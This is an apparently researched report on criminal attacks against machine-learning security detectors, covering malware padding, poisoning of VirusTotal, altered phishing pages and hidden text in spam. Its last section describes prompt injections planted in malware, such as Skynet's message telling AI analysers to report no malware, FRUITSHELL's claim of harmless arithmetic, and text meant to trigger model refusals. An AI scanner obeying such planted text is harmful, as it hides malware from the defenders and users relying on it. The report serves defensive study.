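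Deep Instinct's later post *Emotet’s Vacation is Over* does compare detection rates on VirusTotal, which runs uploaded files through many vendors' scanners. Few scanners flagged Emotet's outer DLL, and more flagged the DLL hidden inside it after decryption, so the encryption and layering seem to have worked. The outer file also contained blocks of harmless code, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the encryption.

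Elastic Security Labs' *BLISTER Loader* describes another loader, whose developer instead started with legitimate files, patching malicious code into genuine DLLs. It reports that new samples had low detection rates. A mostly genuine file might well get a low score from a learned model, but it would also reassure a human analyst, and Elastic describes the target as static analysis in general.

### Files too large to scan

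Much padding is simply meant to make antivirus engines skip the file. Some engines don't scan files above a certain size because doing so takes too much time and memory, according to Trellix's *SuperSize Me*. Criminals add hundreds of megabytes of zeros to their malware to exceed that limit. Zeros compress to almost nothing, so the compressed file is still small enough to email.

SonicWall, another vendor, found an Emotet DLL that had grown from 667 kilobytes to 538 megabytes, about 800 times its original size. ITPro's *Brand-new Emotet campaign socially engineers its way from detection* describes a campaign in which each email carried a 600-kilobyte zip file containing a Word document of more than 500 megabytes.

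Criminals inflate files like these so that the scanner never examines them. This doesn't fool a learned detector, because the model never receives the file. A vendor can respond by raising the scanner's size limit. Intezer's *How Hackers Use Binary Padding to Outsmart Sandboxes and Infiltrate Your Systems* notes that this burdens both sides, since the vendor has to process larger files and the criminal has to move them.

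Inflating a malware file seems to help it evade detection. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Do you want your Agent Tesla in the 300 MB* examines an inflated copy of Agent Tesla, a password-stealing program. The file would have been under 700 kilobytes without its null bytes. Fairly few of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it, but its makers had also obfuscated it with several tools, so its size may not have been the only reason.

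Criminals sometimes seem to make malware files too large for analysts' tools rather than for the victim's antivirus. GoFlateLoader, which delivers the password stealers Lumma, Vidar and StealC, is consistently just over 650 megabytes, VirusTotal's upload limit. VPNCentral's *GoFlateLoader Uses Massive PE Overlay to Deliver Lumma, Vidar, and StealC Infostealers*, which relays 2026 research by the security company Gen, treats the size as deliberate. Exceeding that limit would not by itself get the file past a customer's security product, but it would keep an analyst from uploading the whole file and sharing it with other vendors.

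Padding is common enough to have its own entry in MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking techniques. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* lists the ransomware groups Akira and Black Basta as users of padding. Black Basta used it to stop automatic scanners from identifying the malware, and the state-backed group APT29 used large files to exceed fixed size limits.

### What happened after researchers published a bypass

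Criminals could use an attack on a detector's model that researchers had already published. On 18 July 2019 Skylight announced its attack on Cylance's antivirus without first giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Skylight had taken strings from a video game whose files Cylance's model appeared to be biased towards, and added them to malware.

Skylight and Cylance disagreed about how well the bypass worked. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, Skylight reported success with more than 83% of 384 malicious files, including samples of Emotet and TrickBot. Cylance replied that the bypass was not universal and affected one component in certain circumstances. Its internal tests found a 50% success rate, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling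 of software flaws. CERT/CC considered the effort low in either case, since an unsophisticated attacker could use the method on any malicious program without rewriting it.

Cylance began deploying a fix on 21 July, three days after the announcement. The company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Skylight had also withheld some details to prevent abuse. Criminals therefore had little time to use the original strings, but CERT/CC expected that the remaining features would still allow many similar attacks.

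Neither CERT/CC nor SecurityWeek mentions criminals using the bypass, but this is only weak evidence that none did, since both wrote within two weeks of the disclosure and neither describes looking for such cases. Cylance was in the best position to look, and it knew which strings mattered. Malware containing text from that game would have been unusually clear evidence of an attack on the model, because the text had no obvious use against anything else. In the statements that CERT/CC and SecurityWeek quote, Cylance describes its repairs but doesn't mention searching its customers' files.

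The closest link between the Cylance bypass and crime is a comment by Kremez. When he explained the news text in TrickBot and Emotet to BleepingComputer, he said the bypass had proved that harmless strings could defeat an AI engine. The timing is suggestive, since the bypass came in July 2019 and the first reports of impeachment stories followed about six months later. But crypters already commonly inserted harmless text, and the criminals used news about Trump rather than the video game text used in the bypass. Skylight showed that the right strings could get TrickBot past one product, but not that a CNN article would, or that the criminals had read about Cylance.

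### The ransomware mutants on VirusTotal

The evidence for poisoning has different problems. In the 2020 VirusTotal case, according to MITRE, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples uploaded within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, which records when a program was built. They were almost certainly altered copies of a single file, and McAfee identified the tool that had rewritten its code.

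Several vendors labelled the copies as members of the ransomware family. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a mirror of the text submitted for the catalogue, also says that most of the copies would not run and that they poisoned the data used to train models to identify the family. McAfee could have checked whether the copies ran by trying them. They could have poisoned the training data only if vendors used them for training, and MITRE presents no evidence about that.

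The labels were also defensible, because a broken copy of a ransomware program still consists mostly of ransomware code, and a vendor loses little by blocking it. The damage would come later, if a model trained on many such files learned to recognise traces left by the rewriting tool instead of the ransomware.

The facts also fit motives other than poisoning. The uploader may have been testing whether rewritten ransomware would escape detection. That would make this an attempt at product-tested evasion, and the vendors' labels suggest that it often failed. The uploader may also have been trying out the tool without criminal intent. The broken copies count somewhat against the evasion theory, because a criminal needs files that work, but someone using an automatic tool might upload everything it produced.

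Laboratory work shows that the possibility is worth taking seriously. Košťál and Jureček (2026) trained malware classifiers on data that included altered malware with false labels, and found that evasion increased even when these samples made up only 0.5% of the data. An important difference in the VirusTotal case is that vendors gave the mutants the name of the family they came from.

### Clean files made to look malicious

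In the best-documented poisoning attacks, antivirus products blocked harmless software instead of missing malware. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's product began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, by Microsoft researchers Jia and Batchelder (2013), reports that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers before Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

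The attack had begun the day before. Someone had inserted fragments of antivirus vendors' detection patterns into clean files and uploaded the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that conceals a user's address. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, counted about 300 such files by mid-April. Many vendors flagged them and passed them to one another. Microsoft's automated system misclassified them as disguised malware and generated a signature from the clean part of a file, so the signature also matched genuine printer software.

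A second wave began on 29 April and was still going in October. The attacker sent about 2,000 junk files, apparently to find out where Microsoft's signatures were weak, and nearly caused another false alarm. Two of the doctored files were in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. Vendors had given them in good faith to the services that supplied the laboratory's samples.

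Microsoft's Batchelder and Jia also feared a worse attack, in which someone could use the same weaknesses to make a chosen vendor block a chosen company's software. They examined the previous three months for signs of a trial run and found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive. They also monitored the reports that customers' computers sent through Tor, in case some were fake, and found nothing. The reports on Cerber, TrickBot and Emotet contain no comparable account of what the vendor searched for and over what period.

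Other vendors had similar trouble. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, writes that in November 2012 his company's products wrongly flagged the Steam games client, the QQ messaging program and the game centre of the Russian company Mail.ru. For months, someone had been sending slightly altered copies of these programs with malicious code added, and Kaspersky's laboratory had stored several dozen of them as malware. When the programs' makers released updates, the new versions resembled the stored files closely enough to trigger an alarm. The former chief technology officer of AVG, another antivirus company, recalled about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, ending in early 2013.

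*Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, iTnews' version of an August 2015 Reuters report, describes accusations by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had carried out such sabotage itself for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. The company strongly denied this. The former employees said that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies for copying his products' verdicts. They declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting the company with the printer incident.

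In 2010 Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment in which it had told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them. Boris Sharov, the chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did.

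These experiments support part of the accusation, since they show that Kaspersky Lab knew about the weakness and resented the copying, but they don't show that it sabotaged anyone. Sharov, a competitor with reason to believe the worst, doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked another company. He also questioned the timing of the anonymous claims, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening.

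Nobody has shown that criminals were involved. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense. According to Kaspersky, when affected companies met privately in 2013, some participants suspected another antivirus vendor, and others suspected a powerful attacker who was learning how to adjust malware so that the main products would miss it. The second theory would give a criminal a reason to act, because false alarms earn him no money but knowing what triggers a signature helps him avoid triggering it. Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit because he was more interested in fixing the weakness.

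The systems attacked were also learned detectors only in a loose sense. Microsoft's combined automatic classification with reputation data and patterns written by people, and the failure came from the part that generated signatures. Kaspersky attributed the false alarms to software that compared new files with a database of known malware. Both systems used examples that an outsider had corrupted, but neither company blamed a trained model.

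A model trained on antivirus verdicts could still learn the error. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues inserted small malicious patterns into harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines would flag them, and the false labels then poisoned classifiers trained on them. They present this "label spoofing" as a new threat, but whoever sent doctored printer software to VirusTotal in 2013 had already carried out the first step, making harmless software look malicious, against working products.

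## What have operators of phishing and spam filters seen?

A company that runs a phishing or spam filter can see attacks better than an analyst who has only the criminals' files, because it can log what arrived, how its models scored it and, with email, what users did next. Operators' accounts describe clearer attempts to mislead learned detectors than the malware reports do, and one account includes the best candidate for a case of criminals poisoning a detector.

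### A month of uncertain pages at Norton

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports at the time. Searching for "evasion" produced two results, and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. They then turned to the security company Norton, where two of them worked, to find out whether its analysts came across such attacks.

Norton's phishing detector uses several image classifiers to analyze how a web page looks. For example, one matches the logo to a brand and another detects input forms. Together they produce the page's score, and analysts review the uncertain cases.

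The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022. It gave uncertain results for 9,174 of those involving the 40 domains that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers independently reviewed screenshots of these uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped after 4,600 screenshots, when they had found 100 candidates, or about 2%. The other pages they reviewed had produced uncertain results for more ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the training data or a site, like Netflix, that keeps changing its background.

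| Change to the page | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| A different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several changes. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

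Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking interfere with optical character recognition, the software that reads text in images. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, so they may have developed them against older filters and kept using them because they still worked.

The screenshots don't show why the pages looked as they did. A logo may be blurry because the phisher wanted to confuse a classifier, or because he enlarged a small image. A missing logo may only mean he was in a hurry. The researchers also had no unaltered versions of the pages, so they could not check whether the model would have judged the originals correctly.

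They thought it unlikely that anyone had computed the changes, since changes that took little effort worked, but they couldn't be certain. Choosing pages by eye could also have missed computed changes too faint for a person to notice, so the sample can put an upper limit only on the frequency of attacks that a reviewer would recognise. Every page came from those the detector had classified with low confidence, so the sample excludes any page that it passed with high confidence.

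### Why accounts of the Norton pages differ

Apruzzese and colleagues introduce the case as showing "the lack of evidence of adversarial examples" against a commercial detector. But MITRE, drawing on their paper, reports that the detector's logs contained adversarial examples.

The researchers and MITRE use the term differently. In the case study, the researchers looked for changes computed with gradients and could not identify any. MITRE also counts changes that a person makes by hand. The formal definition in the paper's appendix is closer to MITRE's usage, because it sets conditions on the effect of a change but not on how the attacker found it.

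The accounts also differ on what happened to the pages. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the detector was uncertain about them, and credit the attackers with "some degree of success". MITRE states more definitely that one model failed but the product flagged the pages. MITRE says Norton's research group reported the case, so MITRE may have had details that the paper omits.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) go further in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, saying that the 100 pages bypassed the detector and that the company had more than 9,000 false negatives in one month. But a false negative is a malicious page that the detector judges harmless, and the detector referred the 9,174 cases to analysts. Although Apruzzese is an author of both papers, the original paper's wording is safer to rely on.

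A phisher can benefit even from an uncertain verdict, because the page may stay up while it waits for an analyst. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a median phishing campaign length of under 21 hours. If a blurred logo delays Norton's block by half a day, the page may already have collected most of its passwords. The published accounts don't give the length of Norton's queue.

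Crude changes may also make a phishing page fool fewer people. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people to judge 15 screenshots each. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with genuine ones. The other half saw genuine pages mixed with phishing pages that had evaded detectors, including four from a set of 28 Norton pages. Participants spotted the Norton pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages, but the study did not compare the same page with and without its changes. A careless phisher who never thought about detectors might produce both a blurry logo and a page that people distrust.

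### Larger tests on real phishing pages

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found many of the same changes. The researchers started with 15.7 million phishing addresses from July 2021 to July 2023, supplied by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports from security vendors, banks and internet providers. Their crawler reached 6.1 million of the sites. After removing error pages and uncommon designs, and keeping at most 1,000 copies of any one design, they had 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands.

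Researchers tested seven systems that compare a page's logo or whole appearance with those of known brands. To make the comparison fair, they gave every system the same information about brands. One system took so much computation to run that they tried it on only 4,190 pages.

Several systems did much worse on these pages than in the papers that introduced them. PhishZoo, one of the older ones, caught 78% of the phishing pages, but it also flagged 93% of genuine pages and rarely identified the right brand.

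Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand. They report that attackers get past the systems in three main ways:

- They exploit the steps a system follows, for instance by leaving out the login form that it expects to find.
- They use logos or layouts that a model's internal representation places close to harmless ones.
- They make simple changes, such as recolouring or removing the logo.

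On one real phishing page, the phisher had written Facebook's name in capitals and a different font, instead of the usual lower case. This resembles the most common change in Norton's logs. Both studies also include pages with missing logos.

Ji and colleagues describe some of this as directly attacking the models, but their evidence shows only that the pages got past the models. They had retrained the systems themselves, so phishers could not have tested pages against those versions. A page without a logo can get past a logo detector even if its maker doesn't know such detectors exist. Some failures occurred because brands had redesigned their logos and the reference lists were out of date. Ji and colleagues also tested computed changes, but they made these themselves, using logos from popular legitimate sites.

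The collection may also miss careful attackers' pages. Someone had already reported every page in it as phishing, so it would not include a page that evaded everyone. The researchers also kept only groups of similar pages with more than 20 screenshots, which could exclude an unusual design that a phisher used only a few times. The study makes it more likely that the changes seen at Norton are common among phishers, but it does not settle whether phishers choose them to evade a model.

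Allagan and colleagues offer a reason why phishers might not need anything more elaborate. They define the minimal evasion cost of a phishing page x as

MEC(x) = min { C(x → x′) : f(x′) = legitimate },

where f is the classifier, x′ is an altered version of the page and C is the cost of the alterations. One unit of cost is roughly a change that a phisher can make within a day. Changing a page's links might cost one or two units, while giving its domain a longer history would cost at least four.

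The researchers tested four classifiers on a public benchmark of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. The classifiers were between 93% and 97% accurate on unaltered sites, but the median cost of evading each one was only two units. Most of the changes involved the same few features, and replacing one classifier with another made little difference. If a single change of the lowest-cost kind is enough to evade detection for at least half of the pages a classifier catches, the median cost can't exceed the cost of that change, however sophisticated the classifier is. To raise it, the defender has to use features that are harder to alter.

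This was a simulation, so it is not evidence of what phishers do. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find the fewest changes that would succeed, and a phisher who had to guess would probably need more.

### Harmless words in spam

Spammers have had longer to adapt to learned filters than anyone else. Early filters relied on handwritten rules, and SpamAssassin checked each email against hundreds. According to the online publication 150sec, spammers beat such rules within days by misspelling or inventing words and changing their network addresses. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham proposed a statistical filter that would learn from each user's email how strongly a word suggested spam.

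A filter of this kind adds up the evidence from the words in a message:

L = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where wᵢ = ln [P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legitimate)].

Here b is the filter's starting estimate, before it processes any words. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter estimates the probability that the message is spam as 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

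As an invented example, suppose b is zero and "rewards", "expires" and "card" have weights of 2, 1.5 and 1. Then L is 4.5, and the filter gives the message a 99% probability of being spam. If the spammer keeps those three words and adds ten harmless ones with a weight of −0.5 each, L falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%.

The harmless words would puzzle the recipient, so spammers hide them. Most emails contain formatting code, which can make text invisible on the screen while leaving it in the source that a filter reads. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives an early example from Gmail, whose defences Bursztein worked on at Google. A spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments, and put the names of many reputable web domains in a part that Gmail didn't display. Bursztein calls this a form of keyword stuffing. The names could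 have influenced a learned classifier, or a simpler system that favoured emails with links to trusted sites.

Hidden text is now common in malicious emails. Talos, the threat-research group of the technology company Cisco, reported an increase in January 2025. Its later report, *Too salty to handle*, draws on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025 and describes irrelevant hidden content, called salt, in the headers, preview lines, attachments and bodies of malicious emails. One phishing email impersonating the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield contained an invisible line about soup recipes.

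Salt includes two different tricks. The first is to break up suspicious words. The sender of an email posing as Norton LifeLock put invisible characters between the letters of the brand's name, which stops a filter from matching it. This would work just as well against a fixed list of forbidden phrases. The second is to add a hidden paragraph of ordinary prose and leave the suspicious words intact. This helps the sender mainly if the filter weighs the harmless words against the suspicious ones, so it is better evidence of an attempt to mislead a learned model.

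In one case, Talos found that hidden French words in an English-language phishing email caused Microsoft's email filter to misidentify the language. Like Magika in Gmail, the language detector did not judge whether the message was malicious, but its mistake could affect the checks that followed.

Talos searched for hidden content in emails whose classification customers had corrected between 30 July and 1 September 2025, and found it far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. The comparison is rough because the search also picked up tracking images and layouts for different screen sizes, which legitimate senders use too, and because emails that a product had first misclassified are not a typical sample.

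Talos also considered filters that use large language models. Its researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the source of a real phishing email and asked for the email's sentiment and intent. A little hidden text changed the sentiment from "neutral" to "positive" and the intent from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Unlike a prompt injection, the hidden text contained no instructions to the model. The researchers ran this test themselves on a general-purpose model, and they assumed that attackers know about filters that use language models.

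The largest recent figure comes from the email-security company Barracuda. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports that between April and July 2026 the company detected more than a million phishing emails that promised expiring rewards, points or gift cards. The senders had hidden in the emails random stories, conversations and project notes full of words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book". They hid the text in several ways at once, which kept it out of sight if one method failed.

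Barracuda says that harmless text hidden in emails is increasingly aimed at machine-learning models and language models as well as older filters. It did not publish scores for the emails with and without the hidden text, or say how many reached an inbox. It says the harmless words dilute the suspicious ones, a method that would work just as well on filters from 20 years ago. Hidden stories written by AI also make every email different, and so harder to match with earlier ones.

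But random characters would be enough to make an email unique. The senders chose pleasant, ordinary words, which suggests that they expected a filter to weigh those words. This reasoning is weaker for the news text in TrickBot, which could plausibly have been meant to match a list of approved strings. Hidden prose in spam is probably the most widespread recorded attempt to evade machine-learning detectors, although nobody has published the test that would confirm this.

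### False "not spam" reports

Spammers have also tried to change what filters learn. In a 2008 research demonstration, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. Real spammers can easily supply training data by opening webmail accounts and marking messages as spam or not spam.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts. The bots sent spam and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in those accounts. According to the paper, the false votes caused filters to label spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same network addresses for longer.

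*The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains why such votes matter. Gmail counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, using both its automatic classifications and users' reports. It turned the counts into a reputation score and sent messages from sources with very low scores straight to spam. The reports also helped train the filter's rules.

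In a simplified version, a source's reputation is the share of its messages that count as legitimate:

r = h / (h + s),

where h is the number that count as legitimate and s the number that count as spam. A source with 100 legitimate messages and 900 spam messages has a reputation of 10%. If the spammer adds 1,000 false "not spam" reports, r rises to 1,100/2,000, or 55%. These numbers are invented, but Taylor and his co-authors mention a real weakness that would help him. Many users hardly ever look in their spam folders, so honest "not spam" reports are scarce and false ones have less to compete with.

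Bursztein describes attacks of this kind on Gmail a decade later. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts, which Bursztein says were meant to shift the boundary the classifier had learned.

The Gmail campaigns are the clearest public candidate for criminals poisoning a learned detector. Spammers targeted the data from which the filter learned, and Gmail was in public use at the time. The campaigns are stronger evidence than the VirusTotal mutants, whose uploader and motive are unknown, or the doctored printer software, which exploited how products generated signatures.

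Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts or false reports were involved, how Google established the spammers' aim, or whether any attempt let more spam through. If the reports still fed the reputation system, as they had in 2007, the spammers could have benefited without moving the classifier's boundary. They may not have known or cared which part of Gmail their reports affected. MITRE has no Incident for these campaigns, although Google described them publicly in 2018.

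Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or network addresses. In the reputation example, if the spammer controls 50 accounts and the filter counts at most five reports from each, the 1,000 false reports shrink to 250 and r rises to only 28%. Bursztein also recommends that, before releasing a retrained classifier, the provider compare its decisions with the old one's on the same mail and require it to classify a fixed set of known examples correctly. If Google caught a campaign in one of these ways, the campaign could have been large without affecting users.

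### What spammers can observe

Hidden text and false reports are easier to use if the attacker can find out whether they worked. A spammer can easily do this by opening an account with the email provider, sending himself a message and seeing whether it lands in the inbox or the spam folder. Taylor and his co-authors wrote in 2007 that spammers regularly ran such tests. Spammers also used programs to create thousands of Gmail accounts, and had people solve the puzzles meant to prevent this. They could use the same accounts to test messages and to file false reports.

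Google tried to reveal as little as possible to spammers beyond which folder a message landed in. Its engineers considered sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message was, which would have helped users find misclassified mail but also shown spammers how close each attempt had come to getting through. They saw the same problem with putting spam scores in message headers. Proofpoint did include such scores, which later helped researchers copy its filter. Microsoft's filter adds a header to each message that includes the language it detected, so a sender with a test mailbox could check whether hidden French words had changed the detected language.

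Spammers can also learn from what recipients do. In March 2025 Cisco Talos reported that senders were using the formatting code in emails to track recipients' actions. An action suggests that the message got past the filter, although people occasionally open mail in their spam folders.

Phishers had a slower way to test pages against Norton's detector. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, visit his own page, and wait to see whether the company blocklisted it.

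A spammer on Facebook may see his post vanish, lose his account, have to solve a puzzle or notice nothing. Any of four layers of defence could be responsible, so he has to vary his content, accounts and behaviour without knowing which of these led to his detection. Trying many variants quickly is itself a sign of automation, which the first layer is designed to stop. A layer can also respond without blocking anything. For instance, when there is only weak evidence that an account is fake, Facebook can lower the number of actions the account may take before another layer intervenes.

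Apruzzese and colleagues, who include someone from Facebook's parent company, Meta, say that most malicious activity on Facebook comes from fake or compromised accounts. Attackers also get access through fake advertiser accounts and stolen access tokens, which let a program act for a user. These methods are meant to get past the second layer, which checks whether the account is legitimate. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack judge the content of posts in the last layer. Even if a spammer could always fool one of these models, there would still be three other layers to pass.

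He also needs to post a lot, because few people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses buy a pair. If an account costs him a dollar and each post earns a tenth of a cent, he must publish 1,000 posts to recover the dollar. Ordinary users don't post like that, and the third layer looks for such differences in behaviour. A patient spammer who posted rarely and imitated a normal user would be harder to catch. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook can tolerate missing him at that stage because few spammers will put in so much effort for so little return on each post.

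## Have criminals attacked security tools built on language models?

Some security products now use large language models alongside the scoring models described so far. A language model can explain what a software package's code does, judge whether an email is a scam, or help an analyst sort alerts. Since at least January 2025, people have been putting text meant for these models into malicious programs and phishing emails. Their aim is often easier to establish than that of the criminals behind Cerber or TrickBot, because anyone can read the text and much of it has no other evident use. It is much less clear whether the text has helped a program or email get past a product in use.

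### Why a model can mistake a file for an instruction

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, explains that a typical scanner first gives the model a task, such as acting as a malware analyst and assessing whether a file is dangerous, and then pastes in the file. The model processes both as one run of text and cannot reliably tell where the task ends and the file begins. If the file contains a sentence that looks like a new instruction, the model may follow it, which is known as prompt injection.

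An attacker can put the sentence in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, or in stored text that the program never uses. In an email, the attacker can make the sentence invisible to the recipient.

An attacker who wants a clean verdict may write that the file is safe or order the model to say so. If he only wants to stop the analysis, he may include text that resembles a request for something dangerous, which can make the model refuse to continue. He may also add a very long stretch of filler, which can use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

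A computed attack takes far more skill than a prompt injection, as the Kaspersky team's work on its own product showed. An attacker can write a prompt injection in two lines of plain English, without access to any model. Placed in a comment, the text can't break the program, and the attacker can add it without knowing whether a language model will ever read the file. Attackers could use an optimiser to search for the most effective wording, but the published examples are mostly ordinary sentences or imitations of a tool's own messages.

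These attempts mostly belong in the third grade, model-aimed evasion. An instruction telling a language model to report a file as clean is almost a direct statement of the attacker's intent, whereas padding never shows so clearly why the attacker added it.

### The Skynet prototype

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. Text inside the program gave its name as Skynet, also the name of a much more capable botnet known since at least 2012. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a message telling any AI model that examined it to ignore its previous instructions, do an unrelated task and reply that it had found no malware.

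The rest of the program seemed half-finished. It looked for signs that it was running on an analyst's virtual machine, tried to read files including a private key used to log in to other computers, and started a connection to the Tor network. But it printed the collected data to the screen instead of sending it to anyone, and it set up resources that it never used. The researchers were tempted to call it an isolated component, a test run or a proof of concept.

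The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models released that April, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued the analysis despite the message. The researchers thought the code's author was unskilled at writing prompts and that the attempt was probably not close to working.

Skynet is good evidence that somebody expected a language model to read malware and wrote a message for it. Check Point's researchers speculated that the motive may have been practical interest, technical curiosity, a personal statement or all of these. The Stack reports that the variable holding the message had an obscene name directed at AI, which fits a personal statement at least as well as a serious attempt at evasion. Whoever uploaded the file to VirusTotal may not have written it, since victims and researchers upload files there too.

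The sample provides almost no evidence about whether criminals used the program. Check Point reported no victim and no sign that anyone had deployed it. The researchers also didn't test the message on a commercial security product, so the failure shows only that this wording didn't work on two general-purpose models in their set-up.

Check Point made stronger claims in its publicity than in its research. Its *AI Evasion* called Skynet the first known malware "designed to trick AI-based security tools", a description that omitted the researchers' doubts about motive. Eli Smadja, who manages the research group, said in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the malware was naive but showed attackers had started thinking about ways to bypass AI-based analysis. One unfinished program by an unknown author was weak evidence for a claim about attackers in general, but later cases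 suggest he was right.

### Later cases

Skynet is the only case of this kind among the Incidents in MITRE's July 2026 file. Security companies and journalists have since described many more, including two that may be older than Skynet.

| Case | Date | Who was behind it | Apparent target | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL script and copies of its comment | From January 2025 | Original author unknown; at least four other actors reused the comment | Any language model reading the script | No success against a product known |
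| False add-on for the ESLint programming tool | Uploaded February 2024, reported December 2025 | Unknown data thief | AI code scanners | The text gave the package away to one scanner |
| Gmail-themed phishing email | August 2025 | Unknown phisher | Automated email analysis | Unknown |
| False Booking.com invoice | September 2025 | Unknown phisher | Email scanners using language models | Unknown |
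| Phishing with hidden newsletter text | Reported May 2026 | Unknown phishers | AI email filters | One vendor flagged its example |
| Shai-Hulud and Hades packages | June 2026 | Unknown thieves of passwords and keys | AI scanners for software packages | Stopped some models in a researcher's tests |
| Gaslight, a Mac backdoor | May–June 2026 | North Korea-aligned group | AI tools that sort malware samples | No test reported |
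| Script used against a Ukrainian target | August 2026 | UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group | AI code scanner | Unknown |

Phishers and people who steal developers' passwords are almost certainly criminals. The two state-aligned groups were real attackers, but their cases are weaker evidence about ordinary crime. FRUITSHELL is harder to classify.

### Asking for a clean verdict

FRUITSHELL is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. A comment at the top tells language models that they needn't analyse the script because it only does harmless arithmetic. Fetterman (2026), of Cisco Talos, reports in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that Talos found the same words in nine other scripts, by at least four actors, in the 15 months after someone submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL.

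Google described FRUITSHELL as publicly available, according to Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*. Its author could therefore have been a tester who shared a tool, although Google also reported that the malware was active in the wild. A criminal who downloads a ready-made script may not notice a comment in it, so his use of FRUITSHELL is weak evidence of his intentions. Somebody who moves the comment into a different script has more clearly chosen to use it, so the nine copies are better evidence of intent than FRUITSHELL itself. Some of the people who made those copies may also have been testers.

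The ESLint add-on is more plainly malicious. ESLint checks programmers' code for mistakes. A user of npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, uploaded a package posing as an ESLint extension. On installation, the package ran a script that collected the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. The package also contained an unused line of text with instructions to its reader to forget everything and accept that the code was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package had been downloaded 18,988 times and was still available that December, nearly two years after the first upload.

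Nothing shows that the text helped the package survive that long, and the package could have lasted because nobody examined it closely. Koi Security, which reported the case, had trained its scanner to look for code that tries to manipulate AI tools, and this line triggered the detection. The text may also be newer than the package, since Koi found it in version 1.2.1. If it was there from the beginning, it is more than a year older than Skynet.

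### Making the model refuse

In June 2026 attackers tried to stop a model from giving any verdict on a malicious file, instead of asking it to call the file safe. The file was a sample from the latest wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. It opened with a block of plain English about weapons, followed by the malicious code. According to Cohen, the text was meant to trigger the guardrail, a safety layer that checks a model's input and output and can replace an answer with a refusal.

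Cohen's team gave the same file to several models in the ways that people normally use them:

- Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every set-up, including the chatbot and the coding agent Claude Code.
- Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but its guardrail blocked the response when the team used the programming interface.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local computer read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the hidden code.

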